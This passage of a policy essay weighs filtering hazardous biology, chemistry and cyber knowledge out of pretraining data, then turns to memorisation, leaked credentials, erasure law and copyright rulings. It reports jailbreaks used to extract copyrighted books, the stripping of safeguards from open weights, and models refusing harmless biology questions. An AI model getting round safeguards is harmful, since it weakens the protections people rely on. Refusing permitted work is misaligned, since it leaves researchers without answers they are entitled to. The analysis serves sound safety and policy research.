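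This is consistent with the table because Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the methods at equal medical performance, and their token filter removed more text than the setting that best balanced precision and recall would have. Even with the better method, Rathi and Radford's largest models did slightly worse on biology questions, but not noticeably worse on other sciences or the humanities.

How much a filter harms a model's performance in neighbouring subjects depends largely on where the developer draws the boundary. Shilov and colleagues found that their strict Wikipedia filter hurt performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science far more than their weak one did. Maiwald and colleagues had exact labels, which let them remove viral proteins without making their largest models worse at other proteins.

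### What specialists lose

The filter removes the knowledge that would make the model useful to a virologist. It also mistakenly removed papers on hepatitis and lung transplants, which makes the model less useful to doctors in those fields who have no interest in weapons.

A model trained without data on a subject may still answer questions about it. One model that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer can train such a model to decline medical questions, but how well this works depends on the filter. After the same refusal training, the model whose filter removed individual tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model whose filter removed whole documents declined ordinary requests nearly as often as medical questions.

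Filtering also made models worse at telling removed subjects apart. The filtered models could still separate medical text from other text, but were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to answer neurologists and refuse questions about dangerous infections might therefore need a separate program to sort requests.

The specialist version O'Brien proposed would restore much of the missing knowledge for the people who need it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the gains from filtering come early in training, and concluded that a developer could add dual-use material back fairly efficiently.

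A short course of extra training will not be enough, however. Glarou and Jaggi gave their filtered model of 521 million parameters extra training, and by the time it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, its loss on medical and biology questions had risen slightly. A useful specialist version would need far more text, and the developer would have to check that the extra training hadn't weakened the model elsewhere.

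### The work of labelling

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83 per cent as many operations as training one model. Llama used about two thirds of those operations to label documents and write training examples for the classifier. The compute needed to run the classifier depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained, so the share should be smaller for a frontier model.

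The filter used more machine time than this suggests. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 per cent of the time needed to train one model. The chips must have been idle for much of that time, and better software could presumably shorten the run. The team also reused the filtered data for several models. Still, a developer planning a schedule should not assume that filtering takes less than one per cent of the training time.

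Good labels are harder to get than computing power. O'Brien's team could start from a collection of hazardous papers that experts had already assembled, but a developer worried about a newer danger might have no such collection. The team's classifier was also trained only on English text, and they suspect that translation exercises in the model's training data caused it to make errors.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier that does well in testing can still fail in use. They tried six ways of identifying harmful text and tested most of them on documents written by language models. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so the team used the small model for the first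 pass and Claude for a second check. The model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone worked better, probably because real web pages differ from the artificial documents in the test.

Poor labels can also lead a developer to remove useful text. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the text it targets, but this removes more harmless text, and in their experiments it made models worse across the board. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage that the developer of the world's most capable model would not have.

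### Why the measured losses may be too small

The unfiltered model in the largest of these language-model experiments scored 45 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. A model that weak could not help design a vaccine, with or without virology papers in its training data, so the experiment couldn't show whether filtering removes that ability. Current frontier models can do part of such work, so filtering could remove more of their ability.

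Multiple-choice tests can also miss a loss in capability. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the model whose training data was filtered by keywords alone kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when it could compare the options, but none of it when it could not. Apparently it could no longer produce the answers but could still recognise some of them or find clues in the wording. The same could be true of harmless biology, which may be why O'Brien's team saw little change on the 454 biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi, who hid the options, found a clear one. However, Glarou and Jaggi also used much smaller models and filtered out a broader subject.

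Research also involves many steps, so small losses in accuracy compound. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the project without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. If filtering lowers its accuracy to 97 per cent a step, that success rate falls to 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a careful model would catch some of its own mistakes, but the example shows how a two-point loss on a test could matter a great deal in a laboratory.

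Some factors could also make the losses smaller. Rathi and Radford suggest that a large enough model can learn harmless subjects from whatever text the filter leaves, because large models need fewer examples. A model with search tools can also look up a missing paper. But large models also need fewer examples to learn from the hazardous documents that a filter misses, and Rathi and Radford warn that this could make filtering less effective in very capable models. Developers would then have to filter more aggressively to get the same protection, which would remove more harmless text. The experiments so far don't show which effect is stronger in the most capable models.

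### An experiment that could settle it

Jerry Wei objects that filtering broadly enough to matter would make models too much worse at science, by which he means professional research. Testing this would take at least three large models with the same design and the same amount of training. One would be trained on all the data, and one on filtered data with suitable replacements for what was removed. The third would start as a copy of the filtered model and then be trained on the removed documents. Repeating the comparison several times with smaller models would show how much scores vary by chance.

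Specialists who didn't know which model they were using would then give all three the same tasks, some in the filtered subject and others, such as choosing a vaccine target or working out why an experiment had failed, in neighbouring ones. They would test each model with and without search tools, because a loss that disappears once the model can read the literature matters much less. Separate tests on a harmless proxy for weapons work would show how much the filter had reduced hazardous ability. Testing several filter thresholds would let a developer see how much useful research ability it gives up for each further reduction in hazardous ability.

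Training two models with a tenth of the computing of a frontier run would cost between $100 million and $400 million, based on the price estimated earlier, plus the cost of the specialist training and the experts' time. A leading developer could afford that. Anthropic may already have some of the answers in the unpublished results that Wei described.

The copy trained on the removed documents would be the most informative of the three. If it matched the model trained on everything, a developer could filter its public model heavily and still serve vetted scientists well with a specialist version, so filtering would mainly hurt researchers without access to that version. If the copy performed worse, filtering would also hurt the scientists the specialist version was meant to help.

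## Which hazardous knowledge to leave out

Developers have to choose their filters before anyone publishes such an experiment. The choice is easier for weapon-making instructions, which have few good uses, than for a computer security manual, which has many. The same decision won't be right for both.

### Five tests

Severity matters most, because a filter with everyday drawbacks is only worth having against a very large harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for putting biology near the top of the list. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, whereas the effects of most weapons stay local. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also removed some practical obstacles that used to protect people.

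The developer then has to ask how much the model adds to what a person can already find. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and models and counting only the difference. Existing models already answer many hazardous questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379. The team did not check whether the answers were right, so 379 is an upper limit on how many correct answers a user could get.

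Hazardous knowledge is separable if a filter can remove it without removing much else. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the experiments so far that filtering out a whole field of science can create a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic does not. This is a problem because broader filters also remove more harmless knowledge.

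The number of legitimate users matters too, and so does whether the developer can identify them. A few hundred specialists can apply for access to a separate model, which would be impractical for millions of programmers.

The last test is whether the developer will release the weights. Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for an open-weight model, since nobody can screen its users. They also point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everybody, including users who lack the skill to do it themselves.

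In the earlier illustration, severity and added help determine H, separability and legitimate need determine b, and release determines whether removal at cost R is possible. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for the first four tests.

| | Worst use | What a model adds | Separability | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-specific biology and chemistry | Mass death, possibly a pandemic | Uncertain, probably growing | Fair | Few |
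| Pathogen sequence and function data | A pandemic | Depends on whether the data is already public | Good, because databases label it | Virologists and vaccine designers |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Severe damage, usually repairable | Mostly speed and scale | Poor | Very many |

### How much models help novices

The best evidence on added help comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. One group had the internet, while the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with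 the safety classifiers off.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent of the other group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people in the model group got that far. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

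This doesn't prove that models don't help. With so few successes, the true success rate in the model group could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, or about 17 per cent. The team calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 per cent of the time. Smaller changes could matter when the harm is very large. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 1,800 people in each group, by the standard formula.

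Another limitation is that the trial tested models from the middle of 2025. Those models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Newer models are much stronger in biology, as Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 suggests, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. However, an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

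Planning trials had different results. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet and made far fewer critical errors. Hong's participants had models from the same generation, so a model can apparently improve a plan substantially without making a novice much better at lab work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 67 experts graded plans by 527 non-experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. After the developer added safety training and updated its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the danger thresholds set in advance. That supports using such safeguards on a closed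 model, but someone with open weights could undo the training and remove the filter.

These trials compared having a model with not having one, and none included a filtered model. A developer choosing a filter needs to know how much less a model would help if the documents were left out of its training data. A filtered model would surely provide some help, because it can still plan and troubleshoot. A trial could measure the difference by adding a third group with a filtered model.

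### Weapons-specific biology and chemistry

Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio divide biological knowledge into three tiers. The top tier covers a tiny part of the literature, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens or get round DNA suppliers' checks. They would remove it from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. The middle tier covers research methods with notable potential for misuse, including general methods of engineering viruses, and would be open to verified scientists. Everything else, including general information about risky subjects, would be open to all.

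The top tier easily meets the tests for exclusion, because its worst use is catastrophic and hardly anyone with a good purpose needs a general chatbot to explain it. Safeguards on use also have gaps here. One theme, which the team leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

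A filter built on a narrow definition can still remove many harmless documents, because precision falls when hazardous documents are rare. The protection may also be modest, since a model that still knows the middle tier might work out part of the top tier. That would fit Jerry Wei's observation that light filtering changes little.

The developer of a closed model can accept that, because it can screen questions about the middle tier. An open-weight developer can't verify its users, so it must either make the middle tier available to everyone or leave it out. As with other hazardous data, leaving it out makes most sense if the model would be the most capable one available for download. Scientists would then have to get that knowledge elsewhere.

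The team thinks a similar division may work for chemistry. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so the worst case is smaller and a broad filter is harder to justify. Still, few people have a legitimate reason to read documents specifically about making such weapons, and leaving them out should lose little of value. General chemistry should stay in the training data.

### Pathogen data and graded access

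The specialised biology models described earlier learn from DNA or protein sequences. Function data records what a change in a sequence does, for example whether a virus can still infect a certain kind of cell. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter access as the data becomes more useful for designing a dangerous virus.

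| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
| 2 | Function data on viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Function data on viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
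| 4 | Function data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. English researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, for health records. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the environment.

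The rules would cover only newly created data, because existing sequences are on too many computers. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them, and they would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives.

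The main weakness of filtering protein and DNA data is that an attacker can download whatever the filter removed. Controlling access to the data at its source addresses this weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such control would make it safer to release model weights openly.

The scheme assumes that function data is the scarce ingredient, as its designers admit. Several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting function data will protect less, and the levels will need revision. The scheme also depends on other countries adopting similar rules.

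*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that access matters more for biological AI models than for chatbots because they can't judge a user's intent or refuse a request. The review also describes tests in which ESM3, despite its filtered training data, often reconstructed known hazardous proteins when testers supplied part of the sequence and structure. Few developers have done even as much as ESM3's. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

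Leaving publicly downloadable sequences out of training data is a weak barrier, but it is still a reasonable default for an open biological model because it is easy to reverse. Controlling new function data before any developer has it is a stronger measure.

### Offensive cybersecurity

A description of a software flaw is useful both for repairing the flaw and for attacking it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defence.

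Leaving out data probably can't keep a model from learning to hack. O'Brien's team claimed success only for precise facts, and breaking into a computer is largely a skill. It draws on reading code, understanding how programs use memory and trying inputs that the programmer didn't expect, all of which a model also needs to find and fix bugs. Roland and colleagues did confine cybersecurity text to a removable module, but they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into a computer.

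The other tests also favour inclusion. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill people, but the hospital can patch its software and restore its data. There is no equivalent fix for a population infected with a new virus. Almost everyone who maintains software has a legitimate use for this knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that open-weight models are especially useful to defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own machines without depending on a few companies.

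A developer could leave collections of working malware out of the training data without losing much, but it would also gain little, since a model that programs well could write something similar. The more useful decisions come after training, when developers choose how to monitor a closed model and who may use its strongest version, or whether and when to release an open-weight model. Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. This kind of delay gives defenders time to use the model to find software flaws before attackers have it.

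### What developers report

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists pretraining data filtering as one of five kinds of safeguard that developers use, alongside training after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release.

OpenAI gives more detail than most. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company used classifiers to screen out sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN material. OpenAI considered this an extra layer and wrote that most of its effective measures came after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered out "certain harmful data" on CBRN subjects. OpenAI also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, and concluded that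 it did not reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, which could mean anything from a list of banned websites to a multi-stage classifier. Its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) refers to removing "certain personal information and other sensitive data", but it is unclear whether "other sensitive data" includes weapons knowledge. AIAL's *gemma 4*, an outside assessment, gives a C to the public summary of training data that Google published for the model. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes dropping websites that Meta had ranked as harmful, or that contained adult content or a lot of personal information. This filter targets unpleasant or private material, so it would not remove a virology journal.

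Newer releases vary in how they handle hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters designed for individual harms to future work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open Swiss model, describes checking for dangerous capabilities in versions with the refusals removed, which are closer to what an attacker would use. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available to open-weight developers, but their account of GLM-5.3 covers who got the model and when, not what Z.ai left out of its training.

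To judge a filter, an outsider would need to know how much data it removed, how often it was wrong, and how a matched model trained without it performed. O'Brien and colleagues published all three for their own models, or enough to estimate them, but commercial developers seldom do. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing power used for it, which makes it hard to tell why filtering worked in one case and apparently failed for gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers vary widely in what they share about their safeguards.

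Some secrecy is defensible, since a published list of forbidden terms could help people find hazardous material. Publishing the percentage of documents removed would not carry that risk.

### Open science or a separate model

Many scientists would rather have the knowledge in the model and accept some risk. Leaving it out is certain to hinder many researchers, while the few attackers it is meant to hinder may never appear and might fail anyway. People outside large institutions lose the most, and they are also the ones open-weight models help most.

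Over-cautious safeguards already stop biologists from getting answers to some harmless questions. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, judged the best of their answers better than the one from the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but Marshall and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96 per cent of the dangerous questions, but also nearly a quarter of the harmless ones.

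These refusals came from safeguards applied when the model is used, and a narrow filter on the training data might reduce the need for them. If a model had never learned the top tier, its developer could use a less strict classifier, and the model would answer the question about clinical samples. The open-science objection applies much more strongly to removing the middle tier, which working virologists need.

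Defenders of exclusion reply that those virologists can have a separate model, as O'Brien proposed. Marshall and colleagues also favour access for verified scientists but list several obstacles. Users may share their passwords or fake their credentials, and a developer can confirm where someone works more easily than what they intend. No one has yet set up such checks systematically for AI in biology. Checks based on institutional affiliation would also turn away capable researchers at small or poor institutions, unless someone paid for another way to vet them.

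Access to the specialist model also has to stay restricted. Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved users download some models, which would suit hospitals that can't send patient data elsewhere. But one leaked copy would permanently end the developer's control over who uses the model, so a model trained on the most dangerous material should stay on the developer's servers or inside a trusted research environment.

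## Personal data and copyrighted works

A developer can decide for itself whether to leave virology out of a model, but someone outside the company may have a legal right to object to the use of a patient's record or a novelist's book. That person often finds out only after training has finished. The developer's obligations then depend partly on whether the weights contain a copy of the material, which judges in Munich and London have disagreed about.

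### How a model memorises a text

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorisation for lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer*. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. A text can therefore be in a model's weights even if the model has never output it.

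*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text from books could be extracted from four commercial models in late summer 2025, counting only long, nearly word-for-word stretches. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 per cent.

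Harry Potter is an extreme case. The team tried the procedure on eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised, and most attempts yielded 10 per cent of the text or less. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures show that extraction is possible but don't describe current models. The team warned the companies 90 days before publishing, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

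In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that recent Llama models had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate. They also used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B to rebuild a heavily memorised book from a short opening passage.

Ordinary users seldom see a model regurgitate its training data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, reports that litigants are arguing over a regurgitation rate of 0.00012 per cent, or about one in 830,000. If that rate is the share of replies containing regurgitated text, a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce about 1,200 such replies daily.

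Models memorise some texts and not others largely because of repetition. Training lowers the total loss over all the data, and a passage that appears n times with loss L contributes

n × L

to that total. Memorising a passage that appears a thousand times therefore lowers the total a thousand times as much as memorising one that appears once, and takes up the same room in the weights. The repeats also come at intervals through the run, so each restores what the updates in between have disturbed. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once.

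Pirated copies of a famous novel and quotations from it appear all over the web, whereas a private letter usually appears once, if at all. A large model also has enough capacity to store the whole novel. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 30 gigabytes, and the text of the first Harry Potter book is less than half a megabyte.

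### Secrets in the training data

Private material can be repeated too, without its owner knowing. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open training data. The search found 221,303 different credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that still worked, across 6,003 datasets. They included 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub tokens, and most of the tokens let the holder change other people's software.

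One key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, the conversation went into a published collection of a million chats, and other people copied that collection about 18 times. A developer that gathered several of those copies would have trained its model on the key repeatedly, which is how models memorise strings.

Ayrey's employer sells the scanner, so it benefits when people worry about leaked keys, but it did check that each key worked. It didn't establish which models had trained on the datasets. The count therefore measures how many working keys were available for developers to collect, and a model may have learned none of them.

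The owner of an exposed key can cancel it in minutes, which makes every copy useless, including any in the weights of a model that people have already downloaded. No unlearning method works as well, and a patient can't cancel or replace a medical history. Health records are also harder to find than keys. A program can recognise a key by its format and test it by logging in, but a sentence about a stranger's illness has no distinctive format. Cancelling a key comes too late if someone has already used it. Ayrey estimates that one of the credentials gave access to personal information on 3.7 per cent of the world's population.

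### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for instance if they have withdrawn consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The organisation normally has one month to act, or three if the request is complex, but retraining a frontier model takes about six months.

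It is unsettled whether the right to erasure covers model weights as well as stored files. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that machine-learning researchers often assume it does. In the paper's view, requiring a whole model to be deleted because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the right, since the model also learned from everyone else's data.

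The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, advised in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or that a user could get such data by asking it questions, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every means of getting the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

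This test depends on what people can get out of a model. A model can be anonymous even if a person's blog influenced every weight, as long as nobody can recover anything about the blogger. The same weights might pass the test on a guarded server but fail it as a download, because someone who has them can try attacks that a website would block. Unlearning that only hides a record is also risky, because an attacker can bring the record back with further training.

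The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If erasing only that data isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. Another company that deploys the model should make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before it is deployed, the original breach doesn't make later use unlawful. Developers therefore have a strong legal reason to want unlearning methods that they can prove work.

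In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One clause would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health records, if they find it in training data or a model despite their precautions. If removal would take disproportionate effort, as it currently does for most large models, they could instead suppress the data by keeping it out of outputs and away from third parties.

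### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has several times made companies destroy models, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, to delete both the images and the algorithms developed from them.

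Such an order avoids the technical problem, because nobody has to find the children's data in the weights. It also takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules. But these were specialised systems that their owners could do without. Deleting a frontier model would destroy something worth hundreds of millions of dollars and cut off everyone who uses it, which is hard to justify unless a large part of the training data was unlawful. The order also wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded.

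### Whether the weights are a copy

Copyright owners have an exclusive right to copy their works. If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, the developer may infringe that right just by keeping the model on a server.

| Case | Do the weights contain a copy? | What the defendant has to do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Yes, of song lyrics | Stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them in Germany | Under appeal |
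| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Yes, of six compositions | Stop using them in training, model and outputs; disclose the scale of use; pay damages | Not final |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | No | Nothing on this point | At the Court of Appeal |
| Bartz v Anthropic, California | Not decided | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy downloaded files | Settled |

GEMA collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany. In its case against OpenAI, the court found that the models behind ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics and output them in response to simple prompts. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the judges counted both the memorised lyrics and those in ChatGPT's answers as reproductions. European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges considered that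 this exception covered the copies OpenAI made while assembling its training data, but not the copies inside the model.

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm expects developers to combine output filters with licences or with retraining later versions. However, the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes an order against storing the lyrics as well as reproducing them. If that order is read literally, a filter would satisfy only the ban on reproduction. OpenAI could satisfy the ban on storage by moving the model to servers outside Germany, without changing its weights.

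The Suno case extended this reasoning to a program that generates music. Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. That may well be true, but it didn't help Suno, because GEMA complained about only six songs, and a few popular songs take up very little room. As Conventus Law recounts, the judges compared the model to a compressed music file, which also discards detail and is still a copy. GEMA had supplied only the lyrics, style and title, and the program produced the melody, so the judges concluded that the melody must have been in the weights. For one song this took 176 attempts with the same prompt. The judges thought this rarity made no difference, since repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model towards the tune.

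The court also held that if no technique can prevent memorisation, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. If higher courts agree, a developer subject to German law would have to license such works or leave them out.

The English judge reached the opposite result on an image generator, Stable Diffusion. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge wrote that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", and that they are not an infringing copy and do not store one. The evidence partly explains the difference. GEMA showed that the model in its case reproduced particular songs, whereas the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the works at issue.

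Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even if Getty wins, the ruling may cover only the version that people download, because the weights enter the country only when someone downloads them. People in Britain could presumably keep using the same weights on a foreign server.

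American courts have mostly ruled on training and outputs. Two decisions, in Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, found that training can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had no convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will find a copy in the weights only if the work is easy to extract, which they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley formerly represented Anthropic and Meta in these cases, though the prediction would not help a company whose model reproduces most of a novel on request.

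Anthropic paid to settle claims over its collection of files. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was $1.5 billion and that the judge found over 7 million pirated books in storage. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but not to retrain or withdraw any model.

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court may narrow these differences. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot had used in its answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the judges but does not bind them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar thinks the mining exception generally permits training, which is hard to reconcile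 with the broadest statement in the Suno judgment. But the court may not answer the questions about training, because Szpunar regards them as hypothetical, since nothing suggests that Google trained on these articles.

Szpunar is mainly concerned with articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while answering. Anyone may repeat facts in the news. A publisher's rights apply if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it has no credible and effective countermeasures. Retraining would not remedy this, because the text was never in the weights.

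### Removing data and preventing an output

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating two aims as one. Someone may want their data to have no influence on the model, or may want the model never to produce certain content, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

If a person wants their phone number removed, the developer can delete every page that contains it and retrain, but the new model will still have learned how phone numbers look and can produce that one by chance. A model can also infer facts about a person that no document contained. If it has learned from many people of similar age, address and habits, and a user supplies those details, it may correctly guess the person's illness, even if everyone whose data it used agreed to that use.

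CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, with none of Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey, because people take photographs at Disney World and share them under such licences. To prevent this by removing data, the developers would have to find and remove every image of a Mickey costume or souvenir, and they might remove other cartoon mice as well.

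Preventing a model from outputting data leaves that data in the weights, where it continues to affect the model. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so to stop a chatbot from revealing someone's address, the developer may have to keep the address on file even though the person asked for it to be deleted.

A court could require a company to remove data from a model or to prevent the model from reproducing it. To support a claim of removal, the company would need records of a new training run, while a claim of prevention would require evidence that attempts to extract the data had failed.

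### What each remedy costs

The surest way to keep data from influencing a model is to exclude it before training, provided that the developer finds every copy. European law helps by letting owners opt their works out of commercial data mining in a machine-readable form, but opting out after a model has been trained is too late for that model. A person is harder to find in training data than a book. If someone asks for their photographs to be removed, the developer still has to decide what to do with family pictures and with strangers' holiday photos that show the person in the background.

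Deduplication deletes repeated passages and keeps one copy of each. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Since it also saves compute, a developer has little reason not to do it. But one copy remains, so deduplication can't satisfy someone who objects to any use. A simple program also won't detect a novel whose passages are quoted across thousands of reviews.

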